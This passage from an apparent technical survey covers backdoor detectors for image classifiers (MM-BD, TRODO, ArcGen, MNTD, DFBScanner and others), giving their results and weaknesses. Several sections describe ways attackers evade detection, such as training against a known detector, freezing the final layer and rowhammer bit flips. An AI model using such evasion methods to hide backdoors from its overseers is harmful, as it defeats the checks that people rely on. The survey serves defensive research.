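Detection is harder still when the attacker adds correctly labelled trigger images to the training set to confine the backdoor to its source class. When these images made up 0.3% of the set, CSO's detection rate for the one-to-one patch fell from 96% to 46%. The backdoor still worked on 89% of source-class images but affected only 12% of images from other classes, down from 54%.

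On other architectures, CSO raised detection of patch backdoors from 68% to 92% for VGG-16 and from 42% to 78% for a vision transformer. When the attacker also used correctly labelled trigger images, MM-BD found none of these backdoors, while CSO found 36% for VGG-16 and 20% for the transformer.

The improved version of MM-BD needs clean images, which the original did not. Yang and colleagues used ten per class. Five worked nearly as well, but with one the method wrongly flagged 30% of clean models. The images can be imperfect. Mislabelling 30% of them lowered the detection of one-to-one patches only from 96% to 90%, and blurring them made no difference.

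Neither version is best for every trigger. On traffic signs, MM-BD found only 10% of all-to-one chessboard backdoors and CSO raised this to 48%, while plain Neural Cleanse found 90%. A faint pattern over the whole picture seems to affect the margins only slightly, and Neural Cleanse's search for an unusually small change suits it better.

### A common shift in the features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) build on the same idea of overfitting in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, but they also estimate the backdoor, which they represent as a shift in the network's internal features. They argue that although a patch or a warp changes each picture's pixels differently, it can shift the features of all pictures in nearly the same way.

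Their detector, CEPA, gives every clean image $x$ its own small change $\delta_x$ and looks for a shift $\mu$ that the images share. For a source class $s$ and target class $t$, it minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}_{x}\Big[-\log p_t(x+\delta_x) + \lambda\,\lVert f(x+\delta_x) - f(x) - \mu\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of class $t$ and $f$ gives the features at some internal layer. The first term pushes the images into the target class, and the second keeps their feature shifts alike. The search starts with no change and stops once about 90% of the images reach the target, which keeps the changes small.

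The score is the typical distance of the individual shifts from $\mu$, divided by the length of $\mu$. If $\mu$ has length 10 and the individual shifts typically deviate from it by 2, the score is 0.2. A backdoor should give a low score, because the shift is consistent and large. In a clean pair of classes, each image tends to need a different adversarial perturbation, so the deviations are large compared with the average shift.

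Li, Wang and colleagues report a distinctive signal for four kinds of trigger: patches, warps, a chessboard pattern and a blended Hello Kitty drawing. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with ten clean images per class, and tried the patch on a VGG-16 for CIFAR-100. They suggest running the detector on several layers and keeping the most extreme result. The defender then doesn't have to choose a layer, but false alarms become more likely unless the threshold accounts for the number of layers.

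### Pushing unfamiliar pictures towards a class

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS 2024, introduced TRODO. Out-of-distribution images are unlike those a model was trained on, such as a photograph of a fish given to a road-sign classifier. A well-behaved classifier should have low confidence on these images, meaning that its highest class probability should be low.

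The researchers argue that backdoor training creates blind spots, regions where the model is confident although no ordinary training picture lies there. To check this, they added the attackers' real triggers to unrelated pictures, and the backdoored models became confident about them. TRODO tries to reach such regions without knowing the trigger:

1. It takes a set of pictures and distorts them heavily by bending, rotating, cutting and pasting. They keep some of the look of the originals but no longer show a proper example of any class.
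2. It records the model's confidence on each distorted picture $x_i$.
3. It adjusts the pixels in ten steps to raise that confidence, keeping the total change below a limit $\epsilon$. The result is $x_i^*$.
4. It averages the increases over all $n$ pictures:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\operatorname{conf}(x_i^*) - \operatorname{conf}(x_i)\big]$$

If confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.95 on one picture and from 0.30 to 0.95 on another, the score is 0.75. If confidence reaches only 0.45 and 0.55, the score is 0.30. The search can raise the model's confidence in any class, so the defender doesn't have to test each possible target class separately.

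When the defender has some clean training images, TRODO distorts those. The version without training data, TRODO-Zero, distorts pictures from TinyImageNet instead.

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues support the idea with a proof for linear models and an approximation of two-layer networks. They show that a backdoored model's sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned images times the size of the trigger. If deep networks behave the same way, faint triggers and low poisoning rates should make backdoors hard to detect with TRODO, as they do with MM-BD.

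### Setting TRODO's threshold

TRODO sets $\epsilon$ and the threshold for $S$ using a surrogate, a clean model that the defender trains on other data such as TinyImageNet. The limit $\epsilon$ is the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average confidence to 0.5. To set the threshold, TRODO converts 50 of the surrogate's scores to $-\log(1-S)$ and fits a normal distribution to the results.

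The published thresholds are 1.15 for ResNet-18, 1.02 for a pre-activation ResNet-18 and 0.92 for a vision transformer. The paper's pseudocode compares the threshold with $S$ itself, but an average rise in probability cannot exceed 1, so the thresholds make sense only on the converted scale, where they correspond to average rises of about 0.68, 0.64 and 0.60. A vision transformer with an average rise of 0.65 would therefore be flagged as backdoored, while a ResNet-18 with the same rise would not. The researchers acknowledge that each new architecture needs its own surrogate and settings.

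### Results with and without training data

The main test covered digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and faces. For each dataset and label mapping it had 160 clean models and 20 for each of eight attacks. The attacks included patches, blended patterns, warps, colour changes and input-dependent triggers. The average accuracy for ResNet-18 was:

| Models | MM-BD | UMD | TRODO-Zero | TRODO |
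|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, ordinary training | 79.3% | 75.4% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| All-to-one, adversarial training | 62.1% | 58.0% | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| All-to-all, ordinary training | 48.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 87.5% |
| All-to-all, adversarial training | 37.2% | 57.7% | 78.8% | 86.1% |

Without training images, TRODO was no better than MM-BD on ordinary all-to-one backdoors, but it did better in the other three rows. The resistance a network gains from adversarial training often fails on unfamiliar images, which TRODO uses.

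MM-BD's lowest accuracy, 37.2%, calls for some caution. Half of the models were clean, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 50%. To score lower, MM-BD must have flagged at least a quarter of the clean models, although its intended false positive rate was 5%. Either adversarial training interferes with its statistical test or the comparison understates how well the method can perform.

TRODO's accuracy varied with the trigger and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 79% for sinusoidal stripes to 100% for warps. For blended patterns it was 100% on digits and 76% on traffic signs. Changing the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% made little difference, but the researchers didn't test rates as low as the 0.1% in the CSO experiments.

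The choice of pictures mattered more. For CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 96.8% with STL-10, a set of similar photographs, and 78.7% with small grey pictures of clothing. For digit models, it was 94.6% with the clothing pictures and 70.9% with STL-10. A defender without training images therefore still has to know roughly what the model classifies. Accuracy also varied erratically with the confidence level used to set $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, levels of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 gave accuracies of 85.6%, 91.0%, 81.0% and 87.5%. The default of 0.5 was the best of seven values on four of the five datasets, so a defender who can't tune it on labelled models may get lower accuracy than the headline figures.

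On all-to-one backdoors, TRODO's accuracy was 88.5% for the pre-activation ResNet and 82.8% for the vision transformer, compared with 76.3% and 68.1% for MM-BD. TRODO used a separately tuned threshold for each architecture, so these results don't test whether one threshold would work for all of them.

Both methods did worse on the TrojAI models. On rounds 0 to 4, TRODO's accuracy was 77% to 86% and MM-BD's was 53% to 73%. On round 11, TRODO's accuracy fell to 61% and MM-BD's to 51%, where guessing would give about 50%. DISTIL did much better on that round.

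### What each method assumes

| | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO | TRODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | none | about ten clean ones per class | any similar pictures, preferably clean training images |
| Other models | none | none | a clean surrogate for each architecture |
| Source of the threshold | the model's other classes | the model's other classes | the surrogate |
| Label mapping | most classes are not targets | most classes are not targets | any, in principle |

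MM-BD needs enough classes to fit a curve. With two classes, it would have only one margin left after setting aside the largest. TRODO gives the whole model one score, so it needs no normal classes for comparison, which explains why it works on all-to-all backdoors. But two classes are also a problem for TRODO, because the higher of two probabilities is always at least 0.5. The surrogate therefore reaches the required confidence without any change, and the rule for choosing $\epsilon$ gives zero.

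The two methods also respond differently to a model's overall confidence. Suppose a developer's training method doubles every logit. The predicted classes stay the same and all the margins double. MM-BD's $p$ does not change, because the curve fitted to the margins stretches by the same factor. TRODO's score does change. For example, suppose that before the logits are doubled, the top class's logit on a picture exceeds nine equal others by 0.5 before TRODO's adjustment and by 2 afterwards. Confidence rises from 0.15 to 0.45, an increase of 0.30. With doubled logits, it rises from 0.23 to 0.86, an increase of 0.63, even though the model has no backdoor. TRODO's threshold is therefore reliable only if the surrogate is about as confident as a clean version of the inspected model would be, and someone who has downloaded a single classifier has no clean version to check.

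## ArcGen: a trained detector for architectures it has not seen

TRODO sets its threshold with a single clean surrogate. For another group of detectors, the defender trains a classifier on hundreds or thousands of shadow models to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The defender doesn't have to decide in advance which side effect of a backdoor to measure.

A trained detector may work only on the kinds of attack and network in its training examples. It might recognise patch triggers but not warping triggers, or backdoored ResNets but not backdoored transformers. Early detectors worked better on new triggers than on new architectures. ArcGen, published in 2025, was designed for new architectures.

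### Learning which images to show a network

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained a small set of images whose only purpose is to provoke different answers from clean and backdoored networks. Write $F_n$ for the $n$-th shadow model and $c_n$ for its label, 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The program adjusts the images $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and a simple classifier $h$ together:

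$$\min_{z,h}\;\sum_{n}\mathcal{L}\big(h(F_n(z_1),\dots,F_n(z_M)),\,c_n\big)+\lambda\sum_{m}R(z_m)$$

The term $R$ keeps the images smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. With ten images and 43 classes of traffic sign, $h$ receives 430 logits. Inspecting a new model by running it on these images took about 20 milliseconds, while a version of Neural Cleanse that searched every pair of classes took about 30 minutes.

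*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which works in nearly the same way. Its main addition is that each backdoored shadow model gets its own trigger, with a random position, pattern, opacity and target class. The standard version uses 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models.

The shadow models don't have to be good classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 test, the defender had only 2% of the training data, and the clean shadow models classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models. MNTD still reached an AUC of 0.92 on patches and 0.95 on blended patterns. A version trained only on clean models, without backdoored ones, scored 0.64 on patches and 0.74 on blended patterns.

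### Early evidence on new triggers and new architectures

Kolouri and colleagues made 20 patches for each dataset and used ten for the shadow models and the other ten for the test models. The AUC was close to 1 on digits and CIFAR-10, and between 0.90 and 0.96 on traffic signs and TinyImageNet. The test triggers were new to the detector but similar to those it was trained on, since all were small patches of one size. When the traffic-sign detector was trained on 7 × 7 patches and tested on 5 × 5 patches, the AUC was 0.83. With the sizes swapped, it was 0.80.

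MNTD was tested on more unusual triggers. Trained on small squares and image-wide blends, it detected triggers shaped like apples, hearts, diagonals and watermarks with an AUC of at least 0.89. It also detected all-to-all backdoors, which were not in its training examples, with an AUC of 0.99 or more on digits and CIFAR-10. However, the new shapes fit the same mask formula as the training triggers, and the tests did not include triggers that warp the image.

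There was less evidence on architectures. Kolouri and colleagues call their method agnostic to architecture because it needs only a network's inputs and outputs, but this means only that anyone can compute the score. They did test it on networks with random depths and widths, and on a different family of networks from the one used in training. It still worked but was somewhat less sensitive.

Xu, Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test on cat-versus-dog classifiers with six architectures. They trained MNTD on five architectures at a time and tested it on the sixth, obtaining AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90. This is an advantage of learned detectors, because the outlier tests in Neural Cleanse and MM-BD fail on two-class models. But each AUC comes from only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.07.

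*Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023) replaced the fixed query images with images made separately for each inspected model. Its detector, TRIGS, needs the model's weights. For every class, it searches for one image that minimises the class's logit and another that maximises it. If a model has a backdoor for "dog", adding the trigger is an easy way to lower the "cat" logit, so traces of the trigger should appear in the images. TRIGS can then summarise all the images with pixel-by-pixel statistics, such as the median and the maximum, which gives a signature of the same size for any number of classes. A trained network classifies the signature.

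With these statistics, TRIGS reached AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00 on public collections of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet models. On vision transformers with 1,000 classes, the best version used the images themselves and reached 0.94, with shadow models that were also vision transformers. When the shadow models were small ResNets and the inspected models were VGG16 networks, the AUC was about 0.8 to 0.9.

Hussein and colleagues also ran the published code for Universal Litmus Patterns on the same two public collections. They obtained AUCs of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on TinyImageNet, compared with the originally reported 1.00 and 0.94, and could not explain the difference. A learned detector's accuracy may therefore depend on details of its training as well as on the models it is tested on.

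A later detector, *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), also learns from shadow models. It trains a visual prompt, a change to the input that adapts each model to a second dataset, and then classifies the adapted model's outputs.

### Why a new architecture confuses the detector

*ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plots the measurements that MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns take from different networks. Models of the same architecture clustered together, and models of unfamiliar architectures fell in regions the detector had not seen in training. The difference between architectures can be larger than the effect of a backdoor, so a threshold that suits one architecture can fail on another, as in the earlier example with invented scores for convolutional networks and transformers.

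ArcGen is designed to remove this difference. The defender can submit images to the inspected model and read its class probabilities, but doesn't know its weights, architecture or trigger. The defender needs data similar to the inspected model's training data, and shadow models with the same number of classes.

### From queries to a score

ArcGen submits a set of learned query images $q_1,\dots,q_n$ to the model $F$ and joins the resulting probabilities into one list. MNTD would classify this list directly. ArcGen first passes it through two further layers of a neural network, called alignment layers and written $A$ here, and a small detector $D$ turns the result into a score:

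$$e = A\big(F(q_1),\dots,F(q_n)\big), \qquad s = D(e)$$

The alignment layers should produce features $e$ that reveal whether a model has a backdoor but not which architecture it has. To train them, Yang, Luo and colleagues add an opponent $R$, a network that tries to name the architecture from $e$. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$ for the error in detecting backdoors and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{arch}}$ for the opponent's error, the main training problem is

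$$\min_{q,A,D}\;\max_{R}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{arch}}\Big]$$

The opponent is trained to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{arch}}$, while the queries and alignment layers are trained to raise it. If the features contain no information about which of three equally common architectures a model has, the opponent can only guess, and its average error is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

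This makes the architectures look alike as groups. A second loss works on individual models. The defender plants the same trigger with the same target class in networks of several architectures, and every fifth pass through the shadow models, the program pulls their features together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i(n_i-1)}\sum_{k\neq l}\big[1-\cos(e_k,e_l)\big]$$

Here $i$ runs over the attacks, and $k$ and $l$ over the $n_i$ models that share attack $i$. The loss is zero when the features of all models with the same backdoor point in the same direction.

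ArcGen also sets some of the shadow models' weights to zero at random during training, which Yang, Luo and colleagues call architecture randomisation. A ResNet keeps the same kinds of layers when some of its weights are zero, so this step cannot imitate the different layers of a transformer.

The ArcGen paper justifies the alignment layers with the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class. The theorem makes it plausible that some function aligns the training architectures, but it gives no reason to expect the same function to align a new one, so the case for ArcGen rests on experiments.

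### Results on unseen architectures

The experiments used 16,896 models. For digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the defender trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored shadow models for each of three architectures: a simple convolutional network, ResNet18 and the closely related SENet18. The unseen architectures were MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defender trained on ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, and the unseen architectures included three vision transformers.

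These are the AUCs for patch backdoors, averaged over the architectures in each group:

| Dataset | Architectures | Universal Litmus Patterns | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | seen | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Traffic signs | unseen | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Digits | seen | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Digits | unseen | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | seen | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | unseen | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
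| ImageNet subset | seen | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet subset | unseen | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

On unseen architectures, the two older detectors were close to chance on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, while ArcGen had an AUC of at least 0.80 on every dataset. Although all its shadow models were convolutional, ArcGen also did well on the three transformers, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88 for patches and 0.89 to 0.96 for blended patterns.

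The averages hide one near-failure. On traffic signs, ArcGen's AUC for EfficientNetB0 was only 0.62 for patches and 0.57 for blended patterns. Yang, Luo and colleagues call this an isolated case, but their own tests with other training architectures suggest an explanation:

| Architectures used for training | AUC on EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|
| Simple network, SENet18 | 0.49 |
| Simple network, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.62 |
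| Simple network, MobileNetV2 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.83 |
| SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.90 |
| Simple network, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.73 |

EfficientNetB0 uses the same kind of building block as MobileNetV2. The AUC was at least 0.73 in all six combinations that included MobileNetV2, and 0.62 or lower in the two without it. ArcGen may therefore generalise best to networks similar to those it has seen. Adding the simple network to the best combination made the result worse, so a defender can't assume that adding architectures will help.

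MM-BD's performance also varied with the architecture, although it is not trained on shadow models. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.94 for ResNet18, 0.58 for MobileNetV2 and 0.45 for EfficientNetB0, and it was close to chance on the three transformers. A hand-designed formula can be just as limited to certain architectures as a learned detector, even though it has no training examples to overfit.

### Which parts of ArcGen matter

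Yang, Luo and colleagues removed parts of ArcGen and repeated the traffic-sign test with patches:

| Version | Average AUC, seen | Average AUC, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Without the loss on matching models | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Without the opponent | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Without either | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Without randomly zeroed weights | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Without alignment layers | 0.52 | 0.56 |

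With the alignment layers but without the two losses, ArcGen does no better than MNTD on unseen architectures. Either loss by itself recovers most of the gain, and the loss on matching models adds almost nothing once the opponent is present. Without the alignment layers, the losses act directly on the models' outputs. Tuning the query images alone can't remove signs of the architecture from those outputs, and the attempt ruins detection even on architectures seen in training.

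### Does alignment help with unseen triggers?

The shadow models' backdoors used random patches and blended patterns as triggers. Yang, Luo and colleagues tested the detectors on three kinds of trigger absent from the shadow models: sinusoidal stripes on digits, and warps and reduced colour levels on traffic signs.

| Trigger | Architectures | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal stripes | seen | 0.95 | 0.96 |
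| Sinusoidal stripes | unseen | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Warp | seen | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Warp | unseen | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Fewer colour levels | seen | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fewer colour levels | unseen | 0.73 | 0.81 |

MNTD already detected the new triggers on familiar architectures, and alignment made little difference there. ArcGen did better only when the architecture was new as well. Alignment therefore helps with new architectures, while the ability to recognise new triggers seems to come from the varied shadow models on which both detectors are trained.

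In the near-perfect results, the detector may have been responding to differences in training as well as to the backdoor. On the same two familiar architectures, MNTD's AUC was almost 1.00 for warps, which it was not trained on, but below 0.90 for patches, which it was trained on. The warp attack uses its own training procedure, with extra distorted images, whereas the clean models came from the earlier experiment. A fairer comparison would include clean models trained with the same distortions and no trigger.

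Each backdoored model had a single target class, so the experiments don't show whether alignment preserves MNTD's ability to detect all-to-all backdoors.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows a learned detector can train a model to evade it. Xu, Wang and colleagues added MNTD's score to the attacker's training loss, and every resulting model evaded detection with little drop in accuracy or attack success. To counter this, they draw the weights of the detector's classifier at random for each inspection and tune only the query images, so the attacker can't know the exact detector. Against attackers who trained on their own random version of the detector, this defense had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.95 on the image datasets.

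Yang, Luo and colleagues let attackers fine-tune a backdoored model until its ArcGen score resembled that of a clean model. This reduced the AUC over all six architectures to 0.69. They also added a penalty to make the traces of a backdoor depend on the architecture, but the backdoor then failed to form. They take this as a sign that most traces of backdoors are common to all architectures. It could also mean that this particular penalty made training too hard.

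### The cost of the shadow models

ArcGen needs 1,536 shadow models for each dataset with three training architectures. Each shadow model took 15 minutes to train, for a total of 48 hours on eight graphics processors, and training the detector took another 3.5 hours. Preparing MNTD for digits took about 14 hours on one processor. Once trained, either detector can inspect a model almost instantly. Long preparation followed by fast inspection suits a website that hosts thousands of classifiers for the same task better than someone who has downloaded one.

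ArcGen also needs much more data than MNTD did in its original tests. The defender had 45% of each training set, and on traffic signs, digits and CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models were about as accurate as the models under inspection. Such a defender already has 768 trustworthy classifiers for the task and little reason to use the suspicious one. The method would be more useful to a defender with less data, but these experiments do not show how well it would work in that case.

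The shadow models and the inspected models can be trained on somewhat different data. When the shadow models learned ten ImageNet classes and the inspected models learned ten others, the average AUC for patch triggers on unseen architectures fell from 0.86 to 0.78. A different number of classes requires new shadow models and a new detector.

### What the score means

An ArcGen score has no unit, and it doesn't identify a trigger or a target class that a person could check. A high score means only that the model's answers, after alignment, resemble those of the backdoored shadow models. A defender could set a threshold that only 5% of clean shadow models exceed. This would give a false positive rate for the three training architectures, but not for a new one.

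Some evidence suggests that the scores are not fully comparable across architectures. Yang, Luo and colleagues report an AUC for each architecture and one for all architectures together. On CIFAR-10 patches, the combined AUC is 0.80, while the six separate AUCs average 0.88. If the combined AUC pools all the models, as it appears to, some clean models of one architecture must score above backdoored models of another. The paper measures detection only by AUC, so it doesn't show how many clean models a fixed threshold would flag.

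There is good evidence that ArcGen can rank models of one unseen architecture, at least when that architecture resembles those in training. The evidence that a single threshold works for all architectures is much weaker. Other learned detectors classify a network's weights instead of its outputs, and they too can overfit to their training examples, as happened in the TrojAI rounds.

### Comparing two models on the same image

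Another way to handle different architectures is to learn a translation between two particular networks. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) does this for face recognition. Face recognition systems are open-set, meaning that they must handle people who were absent from the training data, so they turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare embeddings instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

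The method needs two networks that do the same task. It learns a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ that convert one network's embedding $e_1$ into the form used by the other, then measures their agreement on each new picture:

$$s(x)=\cos\big(We_1(x)+c,\;e_2(x)\big)$$

If a trigger makes one network mistake an impostor for another person, the two networks' embeddings should disagree. The networks can have different architectures and training data, and both can have backdoors, provided the backdoors differ. Translating between their embeddings requires only unlabelled face images.

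Unnervik and colleagues tested pairs made from two face recognition networks, FaceNet and InsightFace. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary pictures, the method missed an average of 22% of triggered pictures, and almost half in the worst configuration. Flagging 5% of ordinary pictures reduced the misses to 13% or less. But at that setting, pairs of clean networks also raised alarms on 13% to 31% of triggered pictures, because the trigger disturbed the embeddings even without a backdoor.

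This score rates an image rather than a model, so it can't reveal a backdoor until someone presents the trigger. *Lie Detector* (NeurIPS 2025) uses the comparison to inspect models instead. It measures how similar the internal features of two independent providers' models are and uses inconsistencies between them to recover triggers. The defender therefore needs a second provider that has trained a model for the same task.

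## DFBScanner: detection from the weights, without images

All the detectors described so far run the network on photographs, noise or learned query images. A weight-based detector reads only the numbers stored in the model, without running it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DFBScanner, which reads only the final layer and takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor.

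Every backdoor, whatever its trigger, has to make the final layer score the attacker's class highest. If this always left a recognisable pattern in that layer's weights, one test could detect backdoors triggered by patches, warps or colour filters.

### Why a backdoor changes the final layer

The final layer computes each class's logit from the picture's features $f(x)$, using the class's weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$, called the bias:

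$$z_i = w_i\cdot f(x) + b_i$$

When training reaches a poisoned picture $\hat{x}$ with the target label $t$, it changes the target's weights by

$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(1-p_t)\,f(\hat{x})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p_t$ is the probability that the network currently gives the target. In many architectures the features cannot be negative, so these steps can only increase the target's weights.

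Reese and colleagues describe an early detector from the University of California, San Diego, that uses this effect. It sums each class's final-layer weights and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. A high $Q$ suggests that the class with the largest sum is a backdoor target. For example, if nine classes have sums from 10 to 14 and the tenth has a sum of 20, then $Q$ is 6/10, or 0.6.

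A backdoor doesn't always raise this sum. Suppose the trigger shifts the features by $\delta$, so that $f(\hat{x}) = f(x)+\delta$. For the target to beat another class $j$, the network needs

$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot f(x) + (w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t-b_j) > 0$$

For an ordinary picture of class $j$, the first term is negative, so the other two must outweigh it. Training can do this by making $w_t$ larger, by turning it towards $\delta$, or by raising $b_t$. Yu, Fang and colleagues found different combinations of these changes in different CIFAR-10 models. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, for example, the target class's average weight was unremarkable, but its bias was the largest of all the classes.

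### From 62 indicators to one score

DFBScanner therefore calculates 62 indicators from the final layer. It starts with 12 basic quantities for each class, including the mean and variance of the weights, their overall size, the bias, and how far the direction of the weights differs from that of the other classes. Each quantity also has four versions that compare the class with the rest, for example by counting how many standard deviations it lies from the average. This gives 60 indicators, and the other two combine weights and biases.

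The defender selects $N$ of these indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages them to get a score $s_i$ for each class. DFBScanner then compares the list of scores $s$ with $c$, the average list for clean models:

$$\operatorname{sim}(s,c)=\frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists are proportional. DFBScanner flags the model if the similarity is below a threshold $\lambda$ and reports the highest-scoring class as the target.

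Suppose every class in a clean ten-class model scores 0.5, and a backdoor raises one class's score to 0.9, which lowers the similarity to 0.976. In a model with 200 classes, the same change lowers it only to 0.998, so a threshold of 0.98 would flag the first model but not the second.

Yu, Fang and colleagues set $\lambda$ according to the architecture and dataset. They rejected a simpler threshold on the scores themselves because different triggers and attack methods produce scores on different scales, which leads to many false alarms. They chose the indicators, the clean average and the threshold using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models.

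DFBScanner is "data-free" only after someone has trained the calibration models, which takes data and far more than a millisecond. The clean average lists an expected score for each class in order, so it applies only to models with the same classes. A person who downloads a classifier for an unusual set of classes has no clean average to compare it with.

### Results on the benchmark

The main benchmark had 4,320 all-to-one backdoored models and 382 clean ones, covering ten attacks. With further tests, the number of backdoored models came to 5,124 and the number of architectures to 12. The main results were:

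| Dataset | Classes | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.2% | 7.1% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 98.2% | 7.1% |

Overall, DFBScanner flagged 97.2% of the backdoored models and 4.2% of the clean ones. The paper's headline false positive rate of 0.95% comes from a smaller selection, in which DFBScanner flagged two of 210 clean models.

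The detection rate varied with the architecture, mostly on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| VGG16 | 80.0% | 96.5% |
| CNN6, a small convolutional network | 66.0% | 98.6% |

On TinyImageNet, DFBScanner found 96.8% of the backdoors in a vision transformer. Yu, Fang and colleagues attribute the weak results for VGG16 and CNN6 to their several fully connected layers, because the changes that a backdoor requires can be spread across them. In a separate test with eight patch designs, DFBScanner found eight of 32 backdoors in CNN6 on CIFAR-10, while MM-BD found 14. DFBScanner did much better on other label mappings, detecting all 120 models with all-to-all backdoors.

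The poisoning rate, 10% of the training images, may explain part of this success. If the poisoned images come from the other classes, the target label appears on about 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, roughly twice as often as any other label, and on 10.5% of the TinyImageNet images, more than 20 times as often as any other. A label with far more examples can change the final layer even without a trigger, and severe imbalance caused false alarms for MM-BD. The benchmark's clean models were trained on the ordinary training sets, so the results don't separate the effect of a trigger from that of an overrepresented label.

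Most of the tests also used attacks that appeared in the calibration models, though with other target classes. When one experiment left a random half of the attacks out of calibration, the detection rate fell by three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by one to two on traffic signs and TinyImageNet. This is encouraging evidence about new triggers, but the test set still included the familiar attacks. If the unfamiliar attacks accounted for the whole drop on CIFAR-10, their detection rate fell by about six points.

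A defender with a large collection of models does not need the calibrated threshold. Yu, Fang and colleagues added up to three backdoored models to each group of clean models with the same architecture and dataset, then looked for models with outlying scores. With three per group, they found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones.

### Backdoors written directly into the weights

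An attacker can also add a backdoor to a model that is already running. In a technique called rowhammer, the attacker repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip, which can flip bits in neighbouring parts. If the model stores each weight in eight bits, flipping the first bit of a weight of 5 changes it to −123, so a few flips can have a large effect.

Yu, Fang and colleagues tested two bit-flip attacks on ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10. DFBScanner flagged all 40 backdoored models and none of the 20 clean ones. The San Diego detector found 24 of the backdoored models and MM-BD found 17. The overall size of a class's weights was enough to reveal these attacks, but the average weight was not. Large positive and negative changes usually both increase the overall size, but they can cancel out in the average.

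DFBScanner has an advantage here because bit-flip attacks usually target the final layer, where they need the fewest flips. But it also detected all 64 models backdoored by DFBA, an attack that edits weights along a path through the whole network. DFBA inserts a backdoor in about 11 milliseconds, and DFBScanner checked each model in about a quarter of a millisecond. That speed is useful for checking a running system repeatedly, although an operator with a trusted copy of the weights could find flipped bits by comparing the running weights with that copy.

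### Leaving the final layer unchanged

An attacker who knows the method can train a clean model, freeze its final layer and then retrain only the earlier layers on poisoned data. Against this attack, DFBScanner's detection rate fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. No detector that reads only the final layer can tell the backdoored model from the clean one, because that layer is identical in both. The remaining detections were in effect false alarms on models that happened to be backdoored.

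Freezing the layer reduced ordinary accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9. A milder attack, which penalised differences between the classes' weights and biases, reduced both by less, but DFBScanner's detection rates were still 65% and 57%.

### Probing the head with random features

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a companion method from some of the same researchers. HTell runs only the classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class probabilities. The researchers argue that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, so random features should land there unusually often.

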